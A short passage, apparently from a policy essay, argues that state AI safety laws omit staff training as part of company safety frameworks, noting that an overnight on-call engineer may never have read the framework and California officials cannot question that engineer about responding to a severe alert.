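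Promotion, the fourth component, includes training, which the state laws don't mention. An engineer on call overnight may never have read the company's framework. California officials have no right to visit and ask the engineer about responding to a severe alert.
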